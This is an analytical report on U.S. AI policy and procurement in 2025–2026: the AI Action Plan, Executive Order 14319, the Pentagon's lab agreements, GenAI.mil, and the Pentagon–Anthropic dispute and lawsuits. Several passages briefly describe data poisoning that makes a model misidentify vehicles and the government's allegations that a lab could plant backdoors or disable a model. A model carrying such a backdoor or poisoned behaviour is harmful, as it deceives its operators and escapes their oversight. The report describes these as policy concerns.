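The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 federal actions, according to the law firm Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025). They fall under three headings: speeding up innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in diplomacy and security. Several labs had sent the White House written proposals for the plan.

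The plan recommends actions but does not order them. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), labels each list of actions "Recommended Policy Actions". Many of the items name a lead agency, but they have no completion date or funding. *America's AI Action Plan* (Crossan, Franco and colleagues, 2025), a client alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, also describes the plan as a set of recommendations to the executive branch.

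The plan called for new procurement rules so that the government would contract only with developers whose language models were "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". Trump signed Executive Order 14319 the same day to make this binding. Most of the plan's defense recommendations had no accompanying order, so the Pentagon had to decide whether to carry them out and how to fund them.

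The AI Action Plan argued that the main obstacle to benefiting from AI was often slow adoption by large organizations, not a shortage of models or tools. It called for a "try-first" culture across American industry. Michael Kratsios, who became the president's science adviser, had made a similar argument about defense at his confirmation hearing. He told Congress it would be a shame to lead in technologies such as language models without getting them to the armed forces, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Sullivan had made much the same argument for NSM-25.

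### The plan's defense items

Fifteen of the recommendations name the Department of Defense, and a sixteenth involves a research program led by DARPA, an agency within the department. Another would turn the Senior Military Colleges, which train future officers alongside civilian students, into centers of AI research and teaching, but it does not name the department.

| Recommended action | The Pentagon's part |
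|---|---|
| Identify the AI skills its staff need and train them | Acts for itself |
| Set up a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems | Acts for itself |
| List workflows to automate | Acts for itself |
| Agree on priority access to computing in an emergency | Leads |
| Compare U.S. adoption of AI with that of rivals | Leads |
| Refine its guidance on responsible and generative AI | Leads |
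| Write standards for high-security data centers | Shares the lead |
| Help AI companies guard against hackers and insider threats | Shares the lead |
| Encourage agencies to share information on AI vulnerabilities | Shares the lead |
| Persuade allies to adopt U.S. export controls | Shares the lead |
| Write an AI assurance standard for intelligence agencies | Advises |
| Plan technology diplomacy with allies | Advises |
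| Invest in new manufacturing technology | Takes part |
| Hold a hackathon to test AI systems | Takes part |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Takes part |

The plan called for less Pentagon purchasing than the number of items suggests. Only about half of them concern the Pentagon's own use of AI, and none specifies a quantity of frontier models to buy.

The proving ground attracted the most attention in the defense press, and DefenseScoop featured it in the headline of *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025). The military tests weapons and vehicles at physical proving grounds. A virtual one could presumably test AI in simulations, though the plan does not describe how it would work. The Pentagon was to begin by studying the technical, geographic, security and funding requirements.

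The item on workflows could affect more staff. The Pentagon would examine how it carries out its main tasks and list those it most wanted to automate. A logistics office, for example, might list matching requests for spare parts with warehouse stock. Once the Pentagon had successfully automated a task, it was to "strive to permanently transition" that task to AI as quickly as practicable, and a permanent role in a routine process is worth far more to a lab or contractor than a pilot.

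A permanent change also carries risks. Staff who no longer know how to do the task by hand may not notice errors or be able to take over when the system fails. The Pentagon may also come to depend on one supplier, and OMB's protections against lock-in would not apply if the workflow ran on a national security system. The plan does not discuss either problem.

Another section of the AI Action Plan acknowledges that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense and other work "where lives are at stake". It recommends that DARPA lead research on understanding how models work internally, keeping them under control, and making them resistant to deliberate attempts to mislead them. The difficulty of explaining outputs is a good reason to begin with office and supply work, but the plan's item on workflows covers the Pentagon's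 major "operational and enabling functions", which could include combat operations.

The plan also recommended that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure for priority access in a national emergency. During a major war, the military might suddenly need to run models on far more chips than it normally rents. Under such an agreement, a cloud company could put the Pentagon's work ahead of its commercial customers' work. The plan does not specify who would declare the emergency, what the Pentagon would pay, or how the companies would treat displaced customers. These questions also matter to the labs, which train and run their own models in some of the same data centers.

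The plan proposed new technical standards for classified data centers, so that they could resist attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST would write the standards with industry. The plan also encouraged agencies to use classified computing more. Both measures would help labs reach defense customers, since a model can process top secret reports only in a suitable facility.

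ODNI would publish the assurance standard for intelligence agencies under an existing intelligence community directive on AI, after consulting the Pentagon and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Assurance means evidence that a system works as intended and can withstand tampering. An adversary might tamper with a model by planting false material in its training data so that it misidentifies a certain type of vehicle. The center was also to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with their developers, continuing much of the work that NSM-25 had given to the institute.

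Perhaps the most valuable item for the labs covered all federal agencies, including the Pentagon, the government's largest employer. The plan recommended that the government "mandate" access to frontier language models, with training, "to the maximum extent practicable" for all federal employees whose work could benefit. The recommendation did not bind agencies; someone with the authority to do so would have to issue the mandate. Suppliers could still learn more from it about the possible size of the market than from NSM-25, because many office jobs involve writing, research or analysis that a language model could help with.

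The AI Action Plan separately recommended that the General Services Administration run a "procurement toolbox" from which any agency could choose among several models. This could reduce lock-in, because agencies would have alternatives readily available. It would also make inclusion in the toolbox important to every lab.

Lawyers who advise businesses focused on these opportunities. Skadden told AI developers to study the proposals and respond to government requests for information, because their responses could influence the details. Crossan and colleagues noted that the plan, despite its emphasis on reducing regulation, called for standards, security measures and some restrictions, such as export controls on advanced chips.

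The defense section of the AI Action Plan proposes no limits on what the military may do with AI. It says the Pentagon's use must be "secure and reliable", but a reliable system can still help an agency do something it should not. The 2024 Framework and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons remained in force. In July 2025 it was therefore reasonable to argue that the plan did not have to repeat their limits, but that argument depended on Trump keeping the Framework.

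### Executive Order 14319 and "ideological" neutrality

Trump signed three executive orders on AI on July 23, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14319*. The one that mattered most for the labs' contracts, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), requires agencies to buy only language models whose developers follow two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to distort answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless a user asks for them or can readily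 see them.

Trump gave three examples of the problem, without naming the models. One changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, when users asked for pictures. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but produced them for other races. A third answered that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These examples show that some models gave inaccurate or inconsistent responses, but not how often this happened or whether it affected any government work.

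The order required OMB to issue guidance within 120 days, by November 20, 2025. The guidance had to account for technical limits and let vendors comply in different ways. A vendor could comply with the second principle, neutrality, by disclosing how it had shaped the model, for instance by sharing its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a user types anything. OMB was to avoid requiring disclosure of sensitive technical data, such as a model's weights, where practicable. The neutrality rule is less strict than the order's title suggests, because a lab may be able to keep a contested instruction if it discloses it.

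Contracts must let an agency charge the vendor for the cost of removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke its terms and did not fix the problem within a reasonable period. Removal may cost little for a chatbot that staff open in a browser, but it could cost a great deal for a model built into many agency systems.

OMB issued the guidance, Memorandum M-26-04, in December 2025, after the deadline. The contract terms apply to agreements signed after the guidance, so they did not automatically cover the Pentagon's June and July 2025 agreements with labs. Agencies were to revise existing contracts where practicable. They had until March 2026, 90 days after the guidance, to adopt procedures for checking compliance. The order refers to "each Federal contract" for a language model but does not specify whether this includes the Pentagon's "other transaction" agreements.

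Critics feared that the order would itself distort model outputs. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warned of a "chilling effect" in which developers would avoid building tools that study racial inequality, health disparities or criminal justice reform. It also argued that models used in government decisions might serve Black communities less well if they lacked historical context.

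Trump had partly answered this by limiting the order to federal purchases and writing in it that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. The truth-seeking principle should also protect accurate answers about discrimination or unequal health outcomes. But the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that DEI brings into AI, and a developer may not know when an accurate discussion of them becomes a violation. A cautious company might avoid the subject, especially if it could have to pay to remove its product. The concern is plausible, but the foundation was predicting this effect and had no evidence of it yet.

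The order covers executive and military departments and, unlike OMB's April memoranda, has no general exemption for intelligence agencies. Instead, Trump instructed OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for language models in national security systems when writing the guidance. He did not explain what would justify an exception. The neutrality principle already allows partisan output when a user asks for it, so an intelligence agency might not need an exception to have a model imitate a foreign government's propaganda.

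An exception for national security systems would also help the labs less than it would help the agencies. The principles concern how a company develops its model, and a lab that sells to both civilian and intelligence agencies will usually start from the same model for both. The lab would still have to meet the principles for its civilian customers, even if its classified contracts did not include them.

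## June to December 2025: what the government bought from the labs

The Pentagon had agreements with four labs before the White House published the AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. Its AI office, the CDAO, announced an award to OpenAI on June 16 and awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI on July 14. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, or $800 million in all, and the Pentagon committed about $8 million at signing.

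### The four agreements

All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements, a contract type exempt from many procurement rules. The Department of War notice for OpenAI and the Pentagon's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) describe the work in almost the same words. Each lab was to develop prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains", where "enterprise" means business functions such as personnel and finance. Each agreement pays a fixed amount and drew its first $1,999,998 from research funds for fiscal year 2025. The July notice lists AIQ Phase LLC instead of xAI, but xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* shows that this company does business as xAI.

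| Lab | Announced | Ceiling | Obligated at signing | Total obligated, with date of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | June 16, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (March 31, 2026) |
| Anthropic | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 15, 2025) |
| Google | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $2.0 million (August 15, 2025) |
| xAI | July 14, 2025 | $200 million | $1,999,998 | $1,999,998 (July 14, 2025) |

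Most of the figures in the last column come from HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal contract data. HigherGov's record for OpenAI, *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, showed no real increase in obligations more than nine months after signing. The Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999. The $200 million ceiling appears in the record only where HigherGov reproduces the original announcement.

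The evidence for the other labs is weaker because HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, for Anthropic, and *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013*, for Google, date from a month after the awards, and the Pentagon may have committed more since. Both records list an end date of July 2027, and Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, but the Pentagon said in its notice that it expected the work to finish in July 2026.

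In October 2025, U.S. Cyber Command also signed a one-year agreement with OpenAI, for training on an AI platform, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Cyber Command obligated the full $3.5 million, considerably more than the CDAO had committed by the following March under its better-known contract with OpenAI.

Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* reported that the total would reach $800 million only if the CDAO exercised every option. OpenAI reported $10 billion in annualized revenue in June 2025, so its initial $2 million from the CDAO equaled less than two hours of revenue.

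### What the labs agreed to do

The CDAO (2025) said it wanted the labs to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas". An agent is an AI system that can take actions as well as produce text. In an example from Breaking Defense, a chatbot can suggest a vacation itinerary, but an agent can also book the hotels with the user's credit card. A military agent might detect that a unit is short of a spare part, find one in a warehouse and order it.

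The CDAO did not name the mission areas, but Doug Matty, who then led the office, said they would include warfighting, intelligence and business systems. Breaking Defense noted that the military had already tried agents for staff work while severely restricting projects that would let software use lethal force without human authorization.

The labs described some of the tasks. OpenAI expected to help the Pentagon analyze data on its purchases and programs and defend its networks against cyberattacks, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. It also wanted to improve service members' access to health care. TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’* reported that Anthropic planned to work with Pentagon teams to adapt its models using the department's data. Google offered models and computing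 infrastructure, including access to the AI chips it designs.

In September 2026, The Intercept (2026) published more details from over 400 pages of contract documents it obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The documents cover all four agreements and later amendments, but the government heavily redacted many of them.

The contracts also required the labs to advise the Pentagon about the dangers of their own technology. They were to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", according to an extract published by the AI Now Institute. The Pentagon wanted to avoid being surprised by the risks of models and features that the labs expected to release soon. Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticized OpenAI's policy change in January 2024 and was now AI Now's chief scientist, doubted that labs could do this work well.

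The Pentagon would have good reason to check labs' risk forecasts against its own tests. Labs know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, but a lab that forecasts the risks of its next model for the Pentagon usually hopes to sell the Pentagon that model.

### The program behind the awards

The Pentagon was planning the awards before the AI Action Plan came out, so the plan cannot explain them. A defense official said in June that the Pentagon would announce partnerships with other frontier AI companies "in the coming weeks", according to *OpenAI Contract Will Consolidate AI Efforts at DOD* (2025) by ADC, an association of communities that host military bases. The contract records for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also list a competition through a program solicitation, so the CDAO must have invited proposals before it chose OpenAI in June.

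The CDAO did not cite NSM-25 or any of Trump's orders when it announced the July awards. It credited its own "organic acquisition authority", meaning it could sign agreements without going through another part of the department. It also described a "commercial-first approach" to AI. Breaking Defense connected the awards to a longer effort by members of Congress and defense secretaries to get the department to buy more commercial technology, including recent directives from Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth.

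The four frontier AI agreements that the CDAO began signing in June 2025 most closely match an earlier program, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which was launched under Biden in December 2024 with $35 million for four frontier AI pilots. Both covered the same mix of warfighting and administrative work, and both drew on 2025 research funds. The notices do not mention the cell, so the connection is an inference, though a fairly strong one.

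If it is right, the awards carried out a Biden-era plan under officials who also had Trump's and Hegseth's backing to buy commercial technology. The cell's budget for pilots would easily cover the $8 million obligated at signing but not the combined ceiling of $800 million. To come near that ceiling, the Pentagon would need much more money from Congress or from other programs.

The military had access to commercial models before the agreements. The CDAO was offering several to military commands and Pentagon headquarters through an Army service run on software from the company Ask Sage. Other staff could use models built into Advana, the Pentagon's data analysis platform, or the Maven Smart System, which brings military data together for commanders and analysts. The new agreements added direct work with the labs' engineers.

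### Government versions of commercial models

The labs also created products and sales units for government customers. In June 2025, Anthropic introduced Claude Gov, a set of models for classified work, according to R&D World. Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said the company's first federal deployments had been in national security, more than a year before the July award, so Claude Gov served an existing line of business.

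OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on June 16 (OpenAI, 2025), the day the Pentagon announced its contract with the company. Much of the initiative consisted of existing government products and partnerships, including ChatGPT Gov, grouped under one name. OpenAI also offered custom models for national security.

xAI announced Grok for Government on July 14, along with its own Pentagon award. It promised custom models for national security and scientific work, versions for classified environments, and help from engineers with security clearances, as Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reported. The company also gained a place on GSA's Multiple Award Schedule.

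xAI's rapid entry was surprising for two reasons. About a week earlier, an update had caused Grok to produce racist comments and call itself "MechaHitler". And xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, had recently led an effort to cut federal contracts and then quarreled publicly with Trump, who threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Neither episode stopped the award. The Pentagon told Mathews that it was "excited to work" with xAI and the other labs, and GSA said it welcomed all American companies that accepted its terms.

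Google relied more on its existing cloud business. Its offer to the Pentagon included Agentspace, a product for building and using AI agents, and "air-gapped" systems with no internet connection. Google already had approval to run these systems with secret and top secret data. *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) presented the award as support for the Pentagon's adoption of both AI and cloud computing.

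### Models for a dollar

While the Pentagon paid for prototypes, GSA was obtaining finished products for almost nothing. Through its OneGov program, GSA negotiates a single set of prices and terms for the whole government. On August 6, 2025, GSA (2025) announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large organizations, for $1 per agency. On August 12, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. It announced an agreement for Google's Gemini for Government on August 21.

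xAI charged even less. On September 25, GSA announced access to Grok for $0.42 per agency, the lowest price and longest term of any OneGov agreement at that point. xAI engineers would also help agencies set up the product, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*. Meta had reached a government agreement too, so all five of the main American labs were now working with GSA or other agencies to supply their models.

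GSA linked these offers to White House policy more openly than the CDAO had linked its awards. For example, GSA said Gemini for Government would help advance the AI Action Plan. The first ChatGPT offer came two weeks after the plan, which had recommended giving federal employees access to language models. But GSA had begun negotiating large discounts before then, and in April 2025 it secured a temporary 71 percent reduction on Google Workspace, Google's email and office software. The plan probably gave GSA's existing buying strategy more political support and a clearer focus on AI.

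A lab can benefit from charging a nominal price if agencies find it hard to switch by the time the offer ends. The reseller Carahsoft said in its purchase guide that the $1 Claude offer and agencies' access under it would expire after August 10, 2026. An agency that wanted to keep using Claude would then need a new agreement.

The next ChatGPT agreement let agencies pay for the amount of text they processed, at half OpenAI's usual rates, for 27 months starting in October 2026. GSA said there was no access fee or minimum purchase. These terms reduce the risk of lock-in, because an agency can stop using ChatGPT without paying for unused licenses. But OpenAI's income now depends on how much agencies use its models, and heavy users could face substantial bills after a year of nearly free access. Laura Stanton, a senior GSA official, said agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing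 to a long purchasing process.

GSA credited its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings work out to about $400 per employee. The announcement did not explain how GSA calculated them. If GSA compared the offers with the labs' normal prices, the figure includes products that agencies might never have bought at those prices. The number of employees with access is also a poor measure of how many used the tools.

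### GenAI.mil

In December 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website intended to let more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors use commercial models for office work and other tasks. Google's Gemini for Government was the first product available, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

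The other models took much longer. On December 22, xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) announced that the Pentagon had selected Grok for the platform, but staff could not use it there until August 31, 2026, when ChatGPT also became available. A dispute over the contract limits Anthropic wanted on military use stopped the plan to add Claude. The platform therefore offered frontier models from Google alone for nearly nine months, although the Pentagon described it as a way to avoid dependence on one vendor.

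All three available products are approved for sensitive unclassified data at Impact Level 5. ChatGPT Mil, the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT, helps staff with documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration. They can upload files and build custom versions for repeated tasks, such as filling out travel forms.

Use of the platform grew quickly, reaching almost 1.7 million users by the start of July 2026, according to Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. On September 22, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, still put the total at 1.7 million, more than half of the department's 3 million personnel. He estimated that about 500,000 of those users used generative AI almost every day, according to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*.

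Mazol compared GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users with the roughly 80,000 people who used generative AI at the start of Trump's second term, when the department relied on custom tools from places such as the Air Force Research Laboratory. The 1.7 million includes anyone who has tried GenAI.mil, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the growth if the 80,000 were regular users. Comparing the 80,000 with GenAI.mil's 500,000 frequent users may be fairer, and would still show a sixfold increase.

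That same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) cited a top defense official for the number in its title, which is higher than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the platform. Mazol may have been repeating the July total, from before ChatGPT and Grok attracted new users, or the two officials may have counted users differently. Both figures indicate that a large share of the department has at least tried the platform, but the exact number is uncertain.

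The counts also do not show whether the models save time or improve decisions. Harper reported that staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, but an abandoned agent counts as much as one an office relies on daily. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, was more worried about computing capacity. He said the department needed to match models more carefully to their tasks, partly to reduce the cost of running them. That could mean using a smaller model to fill out a form and saving the largest ones for difficult work.

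### Adoption beyond the public figures

GenAI.mil does not yet show much about classified use. Mazol said the Pentagon planned to bring frontier models to its secret and top secret networks and to "special access programs", which limit information to a small group of cleared people. As of February 2026, Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems, through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Google had approval to run its infrastructure at those classification levels, but that approval did not by itself give analysts access to a particular model.

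Direct contracts can miss much of the government's use of a lab's models. The public record of Anthropic's CDAO agreement showed only $2.0 million, while Claude was reaching classified users through Palantir's software. A Pentagon official cited by Harper said more than 100,000 people use the Maven Smart System, but that figure does not separate those who use a frontier model from those who only look at a map or a database.

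Brookings identified 1,743 federal AI contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026, or about 58 a month. It counted 489 between January 2022 and September 2023, or about 24 a month. Brookings also found a shift toward larger firms. But its count covers the whole federal AI market, not just frontier models, and the later period began more than a year before NSM-25, so the data don't show how much either president's directives contributed to the growth.

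The government's public AI inventories leave out national security systems, and agencies did not have to publish the Framework's inventory of high-impact uses. No intelligence agency appears to have published user numbers comparable to those for GenAI.mil.

Outsiders therefore learn about some of the most serious uses from news reports. Axios, for example, reported that the military had used Claude in the raid on Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The public can estimate how many Pentagon employees have opened a chatbot on an unclassified network, but not how often intelligence analysts or military planners rely on one, or for which decisions.

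## 2026: conditions on the labs, and a replacement memorandum

In 2025, the Pentagon encouraged labs to sell to it. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that set conditions on those sales. Labs would have to let the Pentagon use their models for anything the law allows, and supply new models soon after releasing them to the public.

### The January strategy

Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth told the undersecretary for research and engineering to add standard "any lawful use" language to the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days, by July 8. The wording could cover both new and existing contracts, including the four prototype agreements of 2025.

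He also told the CDAO to make sure vendors could deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes his instruction that this be "a primary procurement criterion for future model acquisition". A lab with good technology but no accredited way to deliver it could therefore lose to a weaker competitor that had one.

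The 30-day target was ambitious, given that Grok took about eight months to reach GenAI.mil after the Pentagon selected it. Labs also control only part of the process, because Pentagon officials must authorize each system. Hegseth wanted officials to rely more on one another's approvals, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

The potential market was large. According to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), Hegseth wanted frontier models for about 3 million military and civilian personnel, at several levels of classification. He also wanted the Pentagon to be able to swap parts of its systems as quickly as commercial firms do, which would make any one lab easier to replace. But this was the department's third AI strategy in about four years, so vendors had some reason to doubt how long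 its details would last.

The strategy redefined "responsible AI". In a speech covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said the phrase now meant truthful AI that the department used securely and within the law. He added, "We will not employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars."

Defense One pointed out that AI would then have to meet only the general legal standard for military force, not a higher one specific to AI. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, still required human judgment over the use of force. But the department's leaders can rewrite the directive on their own, while changing a limit in a contract requires both sides to agree. This difference was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

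### The two limits Anthropic kept

The January strategy extended to every vendor a demand the Pentagon had already made of Anthropic. In the fall of 2025, officials discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin relied mainly on facts that neither side contested.

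Anthropic had already loosened its rules. In June 2024 it prohibited malicious cyber operations, even for approved agencies. By January 2026, its policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. In the negotiations it agreed to remove most of the remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

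The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained these limits in emails to Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold many separate records about people, such as their purchases and public posts. It could then use a model to combine these into profiles of millions of Americans without breaking the law.

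Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The disagreement was therefore largely over who should decide. Hegseth wanted the law to be the only limit and objected to a vendor holding "veto power" over the military.

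Parnell's assurances did not fully answer Amodei. A promise to obey surveillance law does not help if the law has gaps. Directive 3000.09 did not ban autonomous weapons, so an "any lawful use" clause could cover some of the uses Anthropic wanted to exclude.

The Pentagon also objected that a commander in an emergency could hardly wait for Anthropic to approve an exception to one of its limits. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. He called this an "approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policy.

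Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. He did not identify anything the company had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses".

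If the company refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or other agencies. Or the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

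Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also banned every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even in work unrelated to defense.

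Civilian agencies acted quickly. GSA, which had been offering agencies Claude for $1, suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi service. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything involving the company.

The formal designation followed on March 3. Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, and that the model could contain hidden biases or "backdoors" that would give the company secret access. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days.

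Yet Michael kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The penalty was much larger than the loss of a contract. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it. The estimate is the company's own and supported its case, but a ban on dealing with any military contractor would have affected far more than defense work.

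### OpenAI and the other suppliers

OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He also wrote that Anthropic was suffering for supporting AI regulation and not supporting Trump. Amodei ran a competitor that had just lost a customer, so his memo is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's safeguards would work.

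A safety layer, usually software that filters requests, can stop a prohibited use without anyone going to court, while a usage limit in a contract depends on the customer complying. But a customer that insists on "any lawful use" may also object to software that blocks lawful requests.

In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put their AI on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 described the agreements as a historic step that put advanced AI directly in the hands of service members. garymarklevin's blog post *AI and the DoD* listed the companies as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

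According to the same post, the agreements covered "lawful operational use". The phrase is close to the language of the January strategy, but it does not show whether any company negotiated its own limits.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two laws, each of which lets the Pentagon exclude suppliers that pose a supply-chain risk.

| | California case | Washington case |
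|---|---|---|
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on the Pentagon's national security systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to all agencies; Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
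| Early ruling | March 26: judge blocks the measures for the time being | April 8: court declines to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins on most claims | September 25: Pentagon wins, 2–1 |

In California, Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit the law Hegseth used, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier openly insisting on a contract term.

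Her conclusion depended partly on how Claude works on military systems. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, after Anthropic delivers a model it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To change Claude's behavior, Anthropic has to train a new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before approving. In mid-March, Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's stated concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

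Lin accepted that a supplier could do this but noted that many defense technology vendors could do the same. She found that only Anthropic's public disagreement with the Pentagon set it apart. She also found Michael's March 4 email hard to reconcile with his description of a hostile company.

The government's work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model, raised the same doubt. In April, Anthropic offered Mythos to government partners for cyber defense, and according to news reports, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it.

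The procedure was also flawed. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Hegseth said that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record contained no discussion of any. The government conceded that no law supported his ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic.

But Lin did not protect usage limits themselves. She wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor and could end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. A lab that insists on a limit may therefore lose its contracts even if a court blocks a punishment like this one.

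Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, thought Lin had given too little weight to the Pentagon's operational needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed that invoking national security should not end judicial review and that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but he objected to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. His objection is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not by itself justify treating the first one as a potential saboteur.

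The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

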